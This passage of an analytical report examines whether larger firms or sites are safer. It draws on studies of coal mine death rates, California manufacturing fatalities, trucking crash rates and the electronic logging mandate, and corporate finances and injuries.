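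The survey covered 26 technologies, and 415 of 821 eligible companies replied. National companies had adopted an average of 2.8 technologies, compared with 1.9 for regional companies and 1.2 for local ones. The gaps between national companies and the other two groups were statistically significant. Companies with up to $10 million in sales averaged 1.7 technologies, while the three groups with higher sales, ranging from $10–50 million to above $200 million, all averaged about 2.4. The differences by sales were not statistically significant. The similar averages above $10 million would fit the theory that the advantage of size levels off as firms grow, but they would also fit size making no difference among large carriers.

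The averages appear to count only technologies that a company used throughout its fleet, since companies had put about six technologies in at least some of their trucks. This puts large fleets at a disadvantage, because a company that installs rollover prevention in 4,500 of its 5,000 trucks scores zero for it, while one that installs it in all ten of its trucks scores one.

The count also gives every technology the same weight. Mobile phones were the most widely adopted, and 94% of companies reported that at least some of their drivers had one. Fewer than 9% had any trucks with rollover prevention. A phone lets a driver call for help but can also be a distraction, so a company with more technologies on the list is not necessarily safer.

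### Whether small firms lack the money

Sinclair and Cunningham suspected that small firms do less about safety because they have less money and time to spare, but the survey contained no financial data. Cohn and Wardlaw provide better evidence on money, although they measure injuries rather than spending. For 2002 to 2009, they matched injury records from 25,380 American sites with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them.

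About 7,900 sites had data for more than one year, so Cohn and Wardlaw could compare each site with itself over time. When a parent company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), the injury rate at its sites was 5.6% higher the following year. Injury rates were lower when the parent company had more assets. Cohn and Wardlaw regard this as indirect support for their theory, because larger companies usually find it easier to raise money. But a company may also grow by buying newer plants or changing what it makes, and either could reduce injuries without a larger safety budget.

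They then used three natural experiments. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave some of them a windfall. The credit crisis that began in 2007 hurt companies with a lot of debt about to fall due. Rising oil prices gave oil companies more money for their other businesses. Across the three experiments, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injury rates by an estimated 8% to 12%.

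The oil experiment is the weakest of the three because it covers only 150 affected sites, owned by 19 companies. But it excludes the oil fields themselves, where a higher price could also increase the pressure to produce, as Charles and colleagues found in metal mines. Three unrelated events had similar results, which makes it more likely that money itself matters. The results don't show how the companies used the money, and managers might have replaced old machines, hired more people or stopped rushing repairs.

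These results conflict with Filer and Golbe's finding that some firms with more debt had safer workplaces. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the earlier study had a small sample, did not compare each firm with itself over time, and counted violations of safety rules instead of injuries. A firm short of cash could cut back in ways that hurt workers without breaking any rule.

The companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied all publish detailed accounts for investors, and few are likely to be as small as the firms in the federation's surveys. Their study is therefore weak evidence about a ten-person workshop.

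### Why a bigger budget can mean less per worker

Because some safety costs are fixed, a large firm can have a bigger safety budget and more safety practices than a small one and still spend less per worker. At the Ontario averages, an employer with 100 workers would spend about Can$130,000 a year on safety, including Can$76,500 for managing and supervising it. Suppose half of that management work, such as writing rules and choosing equipment, takes the same time regardless of the number of workers, while all other costs rise in proportion to the workforce. An employer with 1,000 workers could then follow the same practices for about Can$959,000. It would spend seven times as much in total but 26% less per worker, and its workers would be just as well protected.

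Higher spending per worker can also be a sign of danger. Ontario's construction firms spend nearly six times as much per worker as its retailers, largely because building work is more hazardous. Alcoa spent its $4 million after three fatal accidents. Using either figure as a measure of safety would rank dangerous workplaces above safe ones.

The same purchase can also improve safety more at one firm than at another. Cantor found that safety technology improved a trucking company's safety record more when its senior managers were knowledgeable about the technology, and a budget does not measure that knowledge.

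Evidence is mixed on whether the extra practices at larger firms reduce injuries. The Institute for Work & Health's *Weaker OHS procedures, policies explain small employers' higher injury risks* (2021) reports that small and large firms had the same injury risk once researchers accounted for their safety policies and procedures. This suggests that small firms could close the gap by adopting the same practices. But American injury records for 2023 show no such disadvantage for small workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 1.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers at sites with up to 10 employees, 3.1 at those with 50 to 249 and 2.7 at those with 1,000 or more. The smallest sites may do less dangerous work, or they may record fewer of their injuries.

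## Death rates in coal mines and factories by size of site and of company

Death records usually show that the smallest sites are more dangerous than the largest. The smallest sites look safer in American injury figures for 2023, but injury figures are less reliable than death records. Most of the death records sort deaths by the size of the site, so they are mainly evidence about small workplaces and much weaker evidence about small companies.

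### Underground coal mines

In 1982 a committee of the US National Research Council reported that the smallest underground coal mines had nearly three times the death rate of the largest. In 1978–80, mines with 50 or fewer workers had about 140 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time workers, those with 51 to 250 had 80, and those with more than 250 had 50.

*Statistical Profile of Accidents at Small Underground Coal Mines*, a 1994 paper by Peters and Fotta for the US Bureau of Mines, describes the committee's mostly unsuccessful attempts to explain this gap. Large mines employ more people away from the working face, where miners cut the coal, so their average worker could be safer even if the face is just as dangerous. This difference in staffing explained at most part of the gap. Company ownership and union status did not explain it either. The ownership result suggests that the size of the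 mine mattered more than who owned it.

Small mines also tend to work thinner seams, where miners have to stoop or crawl. The committee found no clear link between thin seams and deaths, but 78% of mines with 20 or fewer workers had not reported their seam thickness. Peters, Fotta and Mallett, in *The Influence of Seam Height on Lost-Time Injury and Fatality Rates*, later had this information for 99% of mines. They studied the 117 deaths at small mines from 1990 to 1996, excluding mines that used longwall machines, which cut coal along a wide face. The death rate was 104 per 100,000 in seams up to 42 inches high, 107 in medium seams and 130 in the highest. The last figure includes one explosion that killed eight people. Thin seams make some accidents more likely, such as falls of unsupported roof, but they do not seem to make small mines deadlier overall.

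In 1983 the National Research Council committee published a follow-up study of small mines, for which it read 66 reports on fatal accidents and met several mine owners. It found that mines with 1 to 20 workers had twice the death rate of those with 21 to 50, and that small mines open only briefly had higher death rates than those that stayed open longer. The committee found no clear sign that mines became safer as their crews gained experience, although it had expected to.

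The committee suspected that small mines had worse equipment, some of it second-hand, and sometimes hired workers whom large companies would not accept. It also thought that many owners could not afford safety engineers. These suspicions fit the theories about fixed costs and cash shortages, but they were the committee's judgment, not a statistical result.

Peters and Fotta report that between 1978–80 and 1989–91, the death rate fell by 29% in mines with up to 20 workers and by 43% in mines with more than 50. As a result, the smallest mines went from about four times the larger mines' rate to about five times. The table gives their figures for 1989–91, converted to yearly rates per 100,000 full-time workers. "Serious injuries" here are those that kept a miner off work for more than 20 days without disabling them permanently.

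| Workers at the mine | Deaths | Permanent disabilities | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 175 | 228 | 4,820 |
| 21–50 | 97 | 221 | 5,450 |
| 51–100 | 47 | 238 | 5,050 |
| Over 100 | 33 | 183 | 5,240 |

Death rates fall steeply as mines get larger, but rates of serious injury hardly change. Grayson (2001), in *Safety vs. productivity and other factors in US underground coal mines*, found a sharper contrast in the records for 1996. Mines with fewer than 20 workers had the highest death rate, at 261 per 100,000, but the lowest rate of serious injuries. The largest mines had 50 deaths per 100,000 and the highest rate of serious injuries.

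The figure of 261 comes from only six deaths, so the true risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 100 to 570. Mines with 20 to 49 workers had a rate of 58, close to that of the largest mines. One year of data is too little to show that the gap had closed for mines with 20 to 49 workers, but it suggests that the problem was worst in the smallest mines.

### Whether small sites hide their injuries

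In 1989–91, mines with up to 20 workers reported 28 serious injuries for every death, and mines with more than 100 workers reported 159. Either accidents in small mines were far more likely to kill, or small mines left many injuries out of their reports.

Part of the difference is real, because small and large mines have different kinds of accident. Peters and Fotta found that fatal roof falls were about 11 times as common in mines with up to 20 workers as in those with more than 50. Serious injuries from slips and falls, which rarely kill, were more than twice as common in mines with over 100 workers as in the smallest. Seam height may help to explain this, because miners who have to crawl in low seams have less far to fall. The typical seam was 66 inches high in the largest mines and 40 inches in the smallest, and Peters and colleagues found that injuries from slips rose with seam height.

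Grayson tested whether small mines were leaving minor injuries out of their reports. If they were, injuries causing short absences should have made up an unusually small share of those reported, but the share was larger than at other mines. Very small mines also reported the highest rate of lost-time injuries, at 9.8 per 100 workers compared with about 7 elsewhere.

This is good evidence against one kind of concealment, but a mine that hid half its injuries, minor and serious alike, would pass the test. The number of days lost also depends on how soon people go back to work. If miners at small mines return earlier, perhaps because they can't afford to stay home, the same broken wrist could count as serious at a large mine and minor at a small one.

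If a mine reports its deaths but not all its working hours, its calculated death rate will be too high. The National Research Council concluded that underreporting of hours might inflate the rate for mines with ten or fewer workers but could not account for the wider gap.

Factories show a similar contrast between deaths and injuries. Leigh's *Firm Size and Occupational Injury and Illness Incidence Rates in Manufacturing Industries* compared 28 American industries in 1982. Average reported rates were 8.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers in the smallest size class, 15.5 in the class with 50 to 99 workers, and 5.8 in the class with 2,500 or more. Leigh calls these units firms, but the figures come from a government survey of sites. Leigh thought small employers might report a smaller share of their injuries, or might be safer because the owner worked there too and they hired careful friends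 and relatives.

California's records make under-reporting look more likely. The state requires employers to report deaths and any injury that keeps a worker in hospital for more than a day. According to RAND, an American research organisation, from 1992 to 2001 manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers had 11% of the state's manufacturing workers, 18% of the reported hospital cases and 32% of the deaths. The simpler explanation for the gap between the last two figures is that small sites reported a smaller share of their hospital cases than larger sites did. It would be odd if they were far worse at preventing deaths but only slightly worse at preventing injuries that put people in hospital.

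### Separating the site from the company

RAND also made the most useful attempt to separate site size from company size. It began with 17,481 deaths that workplace safety inspectors investigated between 1992 and 2001, about 3,900 of them in manufacturing. The study leaves out road crashes and assaults because inspectors generally do not investigate them.

For each death, the inspector had recorded how many people worked at the site and how many worked for the employer in total. The researchers divided the deaths in each combination of site and company size by the number of people who worked in that combination. The table gives the results for manufacturing in deaths per 100,000 workers a year. It excludes logging, which American statistics at the time counted as manufacturing. The third column gives the lowest and highest rates where several classes of company size fall between the site's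 own class and the largest.

| Workers at the site | Company in the same size class (usually a single site) | Larger company with under 1,000 workers | Company with at least 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.3 | 14.5 to 25.3 | 8.2 |
| 20–49 | 2.3 | 4.1 to 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 50–99 | 2.4 | 2.8 to 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 100–249 | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 250–499 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 500–999 | 3.0 | – | 1.3 |
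| 1,000 or more | – | – | 1.1 |

The last column shows how death rates varied with site size within the largest companies. Their smallest sites had 8.2 deaths per 100,000 workers and their largest had 1.1, so a single company could have very different death rates at sites with the same head office and access to the same money. In mid-sized companies, too, the smallest sites had by far the highest death rates.

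Each row compares sites of similar size that belonged to companies of different sizes. Factories with fewer than 20 workers had a death rate of 3.3 if they were the whole company, between 14.5 and 25.3 if they belonged to a company with 20 to 999 workers, and 8.2 if they belonged to a larger one. Independent factories of this size appear to have been much safer than those owned by mid-sized companies.

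The table gives some support to the idea that large companies are safer, but only at sites with 100 workers or more. For example, at sites with 250 to 499 workers, the death rate was 2.8 where the site was usually the whole company and 1.3 where the company had at least 1,000 workers.

Across sites of all sizes, companies with fewer than 20 workers had 3.3 deaths per 100,000 workers, and those with 1,000 or more had 1.4. Much of that difference arises because large companies own larger sites, where death rates are lower.

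RAND researchers had expected company size to matter more, partly because large employers' insurance premiums depend more closely on their own injuries. Their only explanation for the safety of independent workshops was that the owner is often on site and may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would, but they had no direct evidence for this. One of the researchers, Christopher Nelson, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Seen in Small Numbers* that when a small business adds locations, managing them can push safety aside. Both explanations fit the theory that sites are less safe when the people in charge are further away.

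### Whether mismatched records created the pattern

The deaths and the employment figures came from different sources. For the deaths, inspectors usually recorded the number of workers a company official gave them, and nobody checked it. The employment figures came from the Census Bureau, whose breakdown by company and site covered only 1997. A small disagreement between the two sources could produce some of the highest rates in the table.

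Among companies with 20 to 49 workers, recording some deaths under the wrong site size could greatly inflate the death rate at smaller sites. The study's figures, with logging included, imply that these companies had about 13.4 million worker-years over the decade at sites with 20 to 49 workers, and only about 240,000 at smaller sites. If the true death rate was 3 per 100,000 worker-years at both, there would be about 400 deaths at the larger sites and 7 at the smaller ones. If inspectors recorded a tenth of the 400 as deaths at smaller sites, perhaps because they counted only the workers on that shift, the apparent rate would rise to about 20 at the smaller sites and fall to 2.7 at the larger ones.

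This mismatch certainly occurred in construction. An inspector counts the crew at a building site, but the Census Bureau counts everyone who works out of the contractor's office. For crews of fewer than 20 in construction companies with 20 to 49 workers, the method gave a death rate of 1,507 per 100,000, or one worker in 66 a year. RAND left construction out of its main comparisons for this reason. When it matched deaths and employment by company size instead, the rate was between 15 and 21 for every size of construction company up to 999 workers, and 8.7 for those with 1,000 or more. This is some of the study's better evidence that very large companies are safer, although it doesn't adjust for the type of building work.

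For manufacturing, the researchers ran a second test using inspectors' records for both deaths and employment. They compared factories where someone had died with factories in the same industries that inspectors had visited more or less at random between 1984 and 1995. The pattern should have disappeared in this test if mismatched sources had created all of it.

Small sites still had the highest death rates in this test, and companies with a single site still did better than companies with several. Among the smallest sites, those owned by companies with 1,000 or more workers had about six times the risk of independent ones. The test covered only the more dangerous industries, and it provides no evidence about sites with fewer than 11 workers because inspectors made no random visits to them.

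Among sites with 250 to 499 workers, however, those owned by the largest companies had twice the risk of single-site companies in the second test, but about half the risk in the table. Whether large companies are safer at large sites therefore depends on which data one uses. Both sets of data show the danger of small sites and the poor record of small sites owned by larger companies.

### Different work and broken rules

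Small sites may also do more dangerous work. Logging crews are small, and logging alone accounted for about half of the deaths at manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers. Excluding logging lowers the rate for independent sites of that size from 6.9 to 3.3. In 21 of the 29 narrower industries with enough deaths to compare, the smallest sites had the highest rate, but the gap was usually smaller than in manufacturing as a whole. Even within a narrow industry, the work can differ by site size. For example, a steel mill with 50 workers probably does not do the same work as one with 1,000.

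Another possibility is that small sites break more safety rules. In *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*, a short summary of the study, Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) say that more rule-breaking can explain most of the difference in death rates. Their evidence is that inspectors found serious violations after a similar share of deaths at small and large sites. Because small sites had more deaths per worker, they also had more deaths per worker linked to violations.

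This does not show that the violations caused the gap, because something else could be making deaths both with and without violations more common at small sites. Suppose small sites have 8 deaths per 100,000 workers and large ones have 1, and inspectors find violations after 70% of the deaths at both. Small sites then have eight times the rate of deaths with violations (5.6 against 0.7) and also eight times the rate of deaths without them (2.4 against 0.3). The full RAND report is more cautious, and attributes only "some part" of the higher death rates to rule-breaking.

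### Closing and merging small mines

If small mines are dangerous because they are small, moving their work to large mines should save lives. About 42% of deaths in American underground coal mining in 1989–91 would have been prevented if mines with 50 or fewer workers had had the same death rate as those with more than 100. This probably overstates the benefit of moving the work, because some small mines exist only where the coal is unsuitable for a large one. The estimate also concerns the size of mines, not companies, so one company buying a hundred small mines and running them as before would not necessarily prevent any deaths.

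American coal mining became safer in the 1980s without this kind of shift. The death rate fell by at least 29% in every size class that Peters and Fotta examined. The overall rate fell by only 26%, because more of the work moved into small mines with 21 to 50 workers, which more than doubled their output.

China tried consolidation on a much larger scale. In the late 1990s it had tens of thousands of small coal mines, many run by townships and villages. Over the next two decades, the government closed most of them or merged them into larger companies. Officially recorded coal mining deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to under 1,000 in 2014, while output more than doubled.

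The fall is too large to ignore, even though some mine owners concealed deaths. But China was also buying better machinery and tightening inspections, and the mergers often changed mine size and company size at the same time, so the national figures don't show how much each change contributed. Large state-owned mines also had some of the worst accidents of the period, including a 2005 explosion at the Sunjiawan mine that killed 214 people.

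### Upper Big Branch and current death rates

The worst American coal mining accident in forty years happened at a large mine owned by a large company. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The owner, Massey Energy, was the biggest coal producer in central Appalachia. Federal investigators concluded that Massey had allowed explosive coal dust to build up, kept hazards out of the official safety records, and warned miners underground when inspectors arrived. Massey had annual sales of more than $2 billion and could have afforded to prevent all of this. Civil penalties for the accident came to $10.8 million.

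The disaster shows that the average death rate for large mines is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. At the 1989–91 rate, a mine with 200 full-time workers would average one death about every 15 years, so it would take about 440 years to reach the 29 deaths in this disaster. Massey had also advertised a lower rate of lost-time injuries than the industry average, much as BP's managers had been reassured by their injury figures before Texas City. One disaster does not show that large companies are more dangerous than small ones, and small mines have explosions too.

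Death rates are now much lower. *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026), from the federal mine safety regulator MSHA, reports 28 deaths across American mining in fiscal year 2025, or about 10 per 100,000 full-time workers. Coal mining had 5 deaths and a rate of 8.5, down from 11 deaths and a rate of 17.4 the year before. These figures include surface mines and contractors, so they are not directly comparable with the older ones for underground mines, and they are not broken down by mine size. Deaths are now so few that one accident as deadly as Upper Big Branch would have raised the 2025 rate for coal from 8.5 to about 58.

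## Accident rates of trucking firms

Trucking allows a cleaner comparison of companies than mining or manufacturing because miles driven measure exposure directly, American records link accidents to companies rather than workplaces, and the industry has hundreds of thousands of companies.

Truck crashes are also common enough to study. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates American trucking companies, which it calls carriers. Its *Motor Carrier Safety Progress Report* (2025) lists 156,052 crashes involving large trucks in 2024, with 4,602 deaths, compared with 170,581 crashes and 5,966 deaths in 2022. Newer provisional FMCSA totals, apparently for 2025, show 163,436 crashes and 4,496 deaths for trucks and buses together. None of these totals are broken down by fleet size, so the evidence on size comes mainly from researchers who matched crashes to companies.

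### Accidents and miles at 75,577 carriers

In *Characteristics of Motor Carriers of Hazardous Materials*, Moses and Savage (1993) used federal safety audits of 75,577 carriers from October 1986 to November 1991. The audits recorded each carrier's truck mileage and number of "reportable" accidents over the previous year. An accident was reportable if it killed or injured someone or did more than about $5,000 of damage.

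Accident rates are hard to analyse when most carriers are small. A carrier that drives 50,000 miles a year has a rate of zero in most years, but 20 per million miles in a year with one accident. Moses and Savage therefore used Poisson regression, which uses a carrier's miles and other characteristics to estimate its expected number of accidents, and treats any difference between the actual number and that estimate as random variation. Some earlier researchers had used the logarithm of the accident rate, but had to add an arbitrary amount to every carrier's rate because zero has no logarithm.

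The result for reportable accidents can be written as

expected accidents = e^(−13.719) × miles^0.963 × other factors

The other factors are the share of drivers on trips of more than 100 miles, the type of carrier and cargo, and the audit rating. The exponent, 0.963, is the exposure elasticity. If none of the other factors apply, the formula predicts 0.0078 accidents for a carrier that drives 10,000 miles and 0.66 for one that drives 1 million. The second carrier drives 100 times as far but has 84 times as many predicted accidents, so its predicted accident rate is 16% lower (100^(−0.037) = 0.84). For deaths and injuries, the elasticity is 0.971, so the larger carrier's predicted rate is 13% lower.

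Both elasticities are statistically well below 1, but the effect of size is small. If ten equal carriers merged and the new firm had as many accidents as the formula predicts, it would have 8% fewer than the ten had in total. The table compares the effect of size with the effects of other characteristics, each with the rest held constant.

| Difference between carriers | Reportable accidents per mile | Deaths and injuries per mile |
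|---|---|---|
| Drives 100 times as many miles | 16% lower | 13% lower |
| Hauls its own goods instead of working for hire | 23% lower | 27% lower |
| Hauls hazardous goods but no general freight | 11% higher | 22% higher |
| Hauls both hazardous goods and general freight | 18% higher | 24% higher |
| Rated "unsatisfactory" in its audit | 99% higher | 73% higher |

Carriers that haul their own goods, such as a supermarket chain with its own trucks, have lower accident rates than carriers that haul goods for others. The difference is larger than the one associated with driving 100 times as many miles. Savage suggests in *Empirical Research on Truck Safety* that carriers hauling their own goods take more care because a crash would damage their own cargo. This explanation fits the theory that firms of any size are safer when they bear more of the loss from an accident.

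Even the 16% may be too high, because random errors in reported miles push the estimated elasticity below 1. Suppose one standard deviation in carrier size is a factor of about seven in miles, and carriers typically misstate their miles by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Moses and Savage's method would then give an elasticity of about 0.96 even if large and small carriers were equally safe. Small carriers may also have forgotten or hidden more of their accidents, which would instead make the 16% too low.

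According to Savage's summary of a 1994 paper from the same project, the largest carriers had about half the crash rate of the smallest. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.963, which implies that a carrier that drives 100,000 times as many miles as another would have a crash rate only 35% lower. One possible reason is that the formula assumes the crash rate falls by the same percentage every time size doubles, so it could miss a steep drop at one end of the range.

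The advantage of size was slightly larger among the 13,498 carriers of hazardous goods. A carrier driving 1.5 million miles a year had an accident rate 23% lower than one driving 5,000 miles. At 5 million miles, the accident rate was 27% lower and the rate of deaths and injuries was 17% lower.

Cargo can also confound a comparison by size. These carriers drove five times as many miles on average as other carriers and had 7% more accidents per mile. Anyone who compared the two groups without knowing what they hauled might conclude that large carriers were more dangerous.

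### Safety audits as a predictor

In the audits, inspectors answered 75 pass-or-fail questions about a carrier's records and management, including how it hired drivers and maintained trucks. They interviewed managers but did not examine the trucks or test the drivers. They rated 5% of hazardous-goods carriers and 9% of the others unsatisfactory.

An unsatisfactory rating has a regression coefficient of 0.686, so it multiplies expected accidents by e^0.686 = 1.99. (Moses and Savage report a 90% increase, but their coefficient implies 99%.) For size alone to make as much difference, one carrier would have to drive about 110 million times as many miles as another. How a carrier is managed is therefore a far more useful predictor of accidents than its size.

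The audits have limits as a predictor. The accidents in this analysis happened in the year before the audit, so the rating did not predict them, and an inspector who heard about several crashes may have rated the carrier more harshly. Among hazardous-goods carriers, those rated unsatisfactory had 53% more accidents per mile but no more deaths and injuries.

In a 1996 paper that Savage summarises, Moses and Savage combined the audits with roadside inspections for 20,000 carriers. The 2.5% that did badly in both had twice the average crash rate of the rest. The most informative audit questions were whether a carrier recorded and investigated its crashes and whether it enforced the legal limits on drivers' hours. A carrier doesn't need to be large to do these things.

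A 1997 paper estimated that carriers reduced their crash rates by 43% after an audit led to enforcement or education. If officials tended to audit carriers after an unusually bad year, some of this fall would have happened anyway. But the estimate still suggests that regulators can make dangerous carriers much safer without making them larger.

Audits are most valuable for small carriers, because it is hard to judge their safety from their crash records. At 0.63 reportable accidents per million miles, the average rate for carriers without hazardous goods, a single truck driving 100,000 miles a year would have one reportable accident about every 16 years. Overdrive's *FMCSA safety ratings fall off a cliff* describes the same problem with today's ratings, since small carriers have too few inspections, violations and crashes for a definite judgment.

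### Why later studies disagree about size

*A Firm Size and Safety Performance Profile of the U.S. Motor Carrier Industry* (Cantor, 2014) used federal records from June 2014 and measured firm size by number of trucks. The table gives the averages for five of the twelve size groups. The last two columns show how often roadside inspectors ordered a driver or a vehicle off the road.

| Trucks | Crashes per 100 trucks | Drivers ordered off the road | Vehicles ordered off the road |
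|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 8.6% | 27.4% |
| 2–5 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 29.2% |
| 6–10 | 2.7 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| 21–30 | 3.7 | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| 91 or more | 3.7 | 3.1% | 15.3% |

Large carriers have fewer violations but more crashes per truck. When Cantor adjusted for cargo and for how much of its equipment each carrier owned, larger carriers still had fewer violations, but the link between size and crashes per truck was no longer statistically significant.

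The higher crash rate per truck at large carriers may not mean that they drive more dangerously. If their trucks drive more than 68% further than those of one-truck carriers, they have fewer crashes per mile. Many small carriers in the records may also be inactive. The crash analysis covered 1,380,764 carriers, but only 462,725 had the inspection data needed for the analysis of driver violations. If half of the one-truck carriers were inactive, the active half had 4.4 crashes per 100 trucks, more than the largest carriers.

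Crashes per mile should show whether larger trucking firms are safer, but the mileage data are not reliable enough. Cantor's average for one-truck carriers is 0.0015 crashes per mile, or one every 670 miles, which is over 2,000 times the average in Moses and Savage's data. Either the units are wrong or some carriers reported far too few miles. A carrier that reports one crash and 100 miles can distort its group's average.

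Cantor also reports the government's crash score, which is 24 times as high for one-truck carriers as for those with more than 90 trucks. This gap is probably misleading as evidence that large carriers are safer. Only 79,948 carriers had a score in Cantor's analysis, apparently because a carrier needs a recorded crash to get one, which leaves out the many small carriers with no crashes. A one-truck carrier with one crash has 100 crashes per 100 trucks, while a carrier with 200 trucks and eight crashes has four per 100.

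*Technology, Firm Size, and Safety* (Cantor, Corsi and colleagues, 2016), a journal paper from the same project, concluded more confidently that larger carriers were safer, as measured by their "number of crashes" and three kinds of violation, though the effect varied with the type of freight. A raw count could hardly favour large carriers, which run more trucks, so the paper presumably adjusted the count for fleet size. If it used the government's crash score, the finding has the same weakness.

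*Owner-Operator versus Company-Driver Safety Performance Analysis* (Cantor, 2016) measured crashes per truck for about 87,000 carriers. Larger carriers had lower rates, and the result was statistically significant. However, the effect of each extra truck is reported as −0.000, rounded to three decimals, so a carrier with 100 more trucks could have anything from almost no advantage to about 5 fewer crashes per 100 trucks. The average was 11.7 crashes per 100 trucks, more than five times the figure for one-truck carriers in the 2014 study, which suggests that the two studies cover very different carriers.

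The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's analysis for Congress found no significant difference in crash rates between small carriers and those with 20 or more roadside inspections, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

The evidence that large carriers commit fewer violations is much stronger than the evidence that they have fewer crashes. But the violation figures may exaggerate the gap between large and small carriers, because inspectors don't choose trucks entirely at random. If they stop some carriers' trucks mainly when the trucks look neglected, they will find more faults per inspection at those carriers than they would in a random sample.

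### Growing and shrinking carriers

All these studies compare different carriers at one time. *Effects of Motor Carriers' Growth or Contraction on Safety* (Miller, Schwieterman and Bolumole, 2018) instead examined how changes in fleet size were related to safety at 1,127 large for-hire carriers from December 2010 to December 2016. Growth was worse for driving safety than for vehicle maintenance, while the reverse was true of contraction.

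A plausible explanation is that a growing carrier has to hire and train many new drivers at once, while its newly bought trucks need few repairs. A shrinking carrier can keep its experienced drivers but may delay repairs and replacements to save money. Such delays would fit the theory that firms short of cash make safety cuts whose effects take time to appear.

The study is consistent with large carriers being safer, because a carrier could become less safe while it grows and then safer than before once it has trained its new drivers. But the study does mean the merger calculation above may be wrong for the first few years.

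FMCSA's scoring method could also explain part of the result. FMCSA divides unsafe-driving violations by fleet size and maintenance violations by the number of inspections. If a growing carrier is slow to report its new trucks, the delay worsens its driving score even when its drivers are as careful as before, but doesn't affect its maintenance score.

### How small and large carriers responded to electronic logging

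The US government limits truck drivers' working hours, and for decades drivers recorded those hours in paper logs that were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017 the government required nearly all drivers to use electronic logging devices, and it began strict enforcement on 1 April 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule mainly affected smaller carriers.

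Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller used the federal mandate for truck monitoring devices as a natural experiment. They analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, with eight large carriers as the comparison group, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. After the mandate took effect, one-truck carriers had 43% fewer violations of the rules on driving hours but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely.

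Most of these drivers earn more when they drive more miles. A driver who used to work an extra hour and hide it in the log now has to stop on time but can make up some of the lost income by driving faster. The devices recorded working hours but not tailgating or careless lane changes.

MH&L's *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports earlier, simpler comparisons by the three researchers. Between similar periods of 2017 and 2018, weekly unsafe-driving violations rose by 43% at one-truck carriers, 19% at carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5% at large ones. Weekly crashes rose by 11.6% at one-truck carriers and fell slightly at large ones, though the fall was not statistically significant.

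The crash figures are counts, so they may have risen because small carriers drove more in 2018. The researchers adjusted for total freight volume and the number of registered carriers, but not for the miles small carriers drove. The evidence that the rule failed to reduce small carriers' crashes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased them.

The large carriers in the comparison already had the devices and may have had the same problem when they first installed them, so the experiment doesn't show that size itself makes drivers respond differently. But many large carriers can afford to leave spare trailers at customers' sites, so their drivers can swap trailers without waiting, which could help them keep to the limits. Drivers for small carriers often have to wait for loading or unloading, and may then hurry to make up the time.

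### New entrants, reopened firms and missing data

The average for small carriers includes new businesses, which may be less safe because they are inexperienced. Moses and Savage had age data for the 91% of hazardous-goods carriers that were incorporated. They found no link between age and the rate of reportable accidents, and carriers incorporated for 30 years had a 22% higher rate of deaths and injuries than new ones. But some owners had run their businesses for years before incorporating, so a "new" carrier could be experienced.

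There are no good recent figures to compare with this. FCCR's *New Carriers See Increased Crash Rates, FMCSA Data Reveals* reports that carriers that started in 2018 were involved in about 1.3% of truck and bus crashes that year and 3.5% in 2021. Those are shares of all crashes, not crash rates, and they could have risen even if crash rates did not, because carriers that started partway through 2018 had less time to crash that year and those still operating in 2021 may have bought more trucks.

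Some new carriers are old ones under another name. An owner with a bad record or unpaid fines can close the company, register a new one and keep using the same trucks and drivers. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that 18% of new applicants that showed signs of having done this had been in a severe crash, compared with 6% of other new applicants. These figures don't adjust for miles driven, but they suggest that the practice is dangerous.

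Reopening under a new name also hides part of the risk of small carriers. If a company with ten trucks has four crashes and then reopens, the crashes stay on the old company's record and the new one starts with none. A carrier with 5,000 trucks and long-term contracts would find this much harder to do, so large carriers probably have more reason to protect their reputations.

Large carriers also have more staff to improve their official records. Under a programme that FMCSA piloted and then made permanent in 2020, carriers can ask it to exclude crashes they could not have prevented from their records. Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, reports that carriers with one truck disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, or 0.1%, while those with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291, or 9.2%. Scott and Balthrop found that the corrected records made large carriers look safer relative to independent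 drivers but predicted future crashes no better.

Crash rates also depend on figures that carriers report themselves. FreightWaves' *FMCSA crash data highlights growing safety concerns* notes that carriers update their number of drivers only every two years, and that as many as 30% to 40% of crashes may go unreported. If a carrier grows from 150 to 300 drivers between updates, its crash rate will look twice as high as it is. Errors of this size could hide or create a 16% difference between large and small carriers.

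## Accidents at chemical plants and the finances of their owners

Researchers can learn little from trucking records about process accidents, which are a particular danger at chemical plants. Most plants never have a serious one, so researchers need records from thousands of plants to compare large plants with small ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected such records since 1999 under its Risk Management Program. Researchers have used them to study how accidents relate to plant size and to the finances of the companies that own the plants.

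### The register and its measure of hazard

A plant must register if it holds more than a set amount of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals. The register includes refineries and chemical manufacturers, but also waterworks, farm suppliers and refrigerated warehouses. Each plant must report any accident in the previous five years that caused deaths, injuries or significant damage, or that led neighbours to evacuate or shelter indoors. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) analysed the first filings, which 15,145 plants made in 1999 and 2000. These plants reported 1,896 accidents, which killed 32 workers and injured about 1,900. Only 7.7% of the plants reported any accidents.

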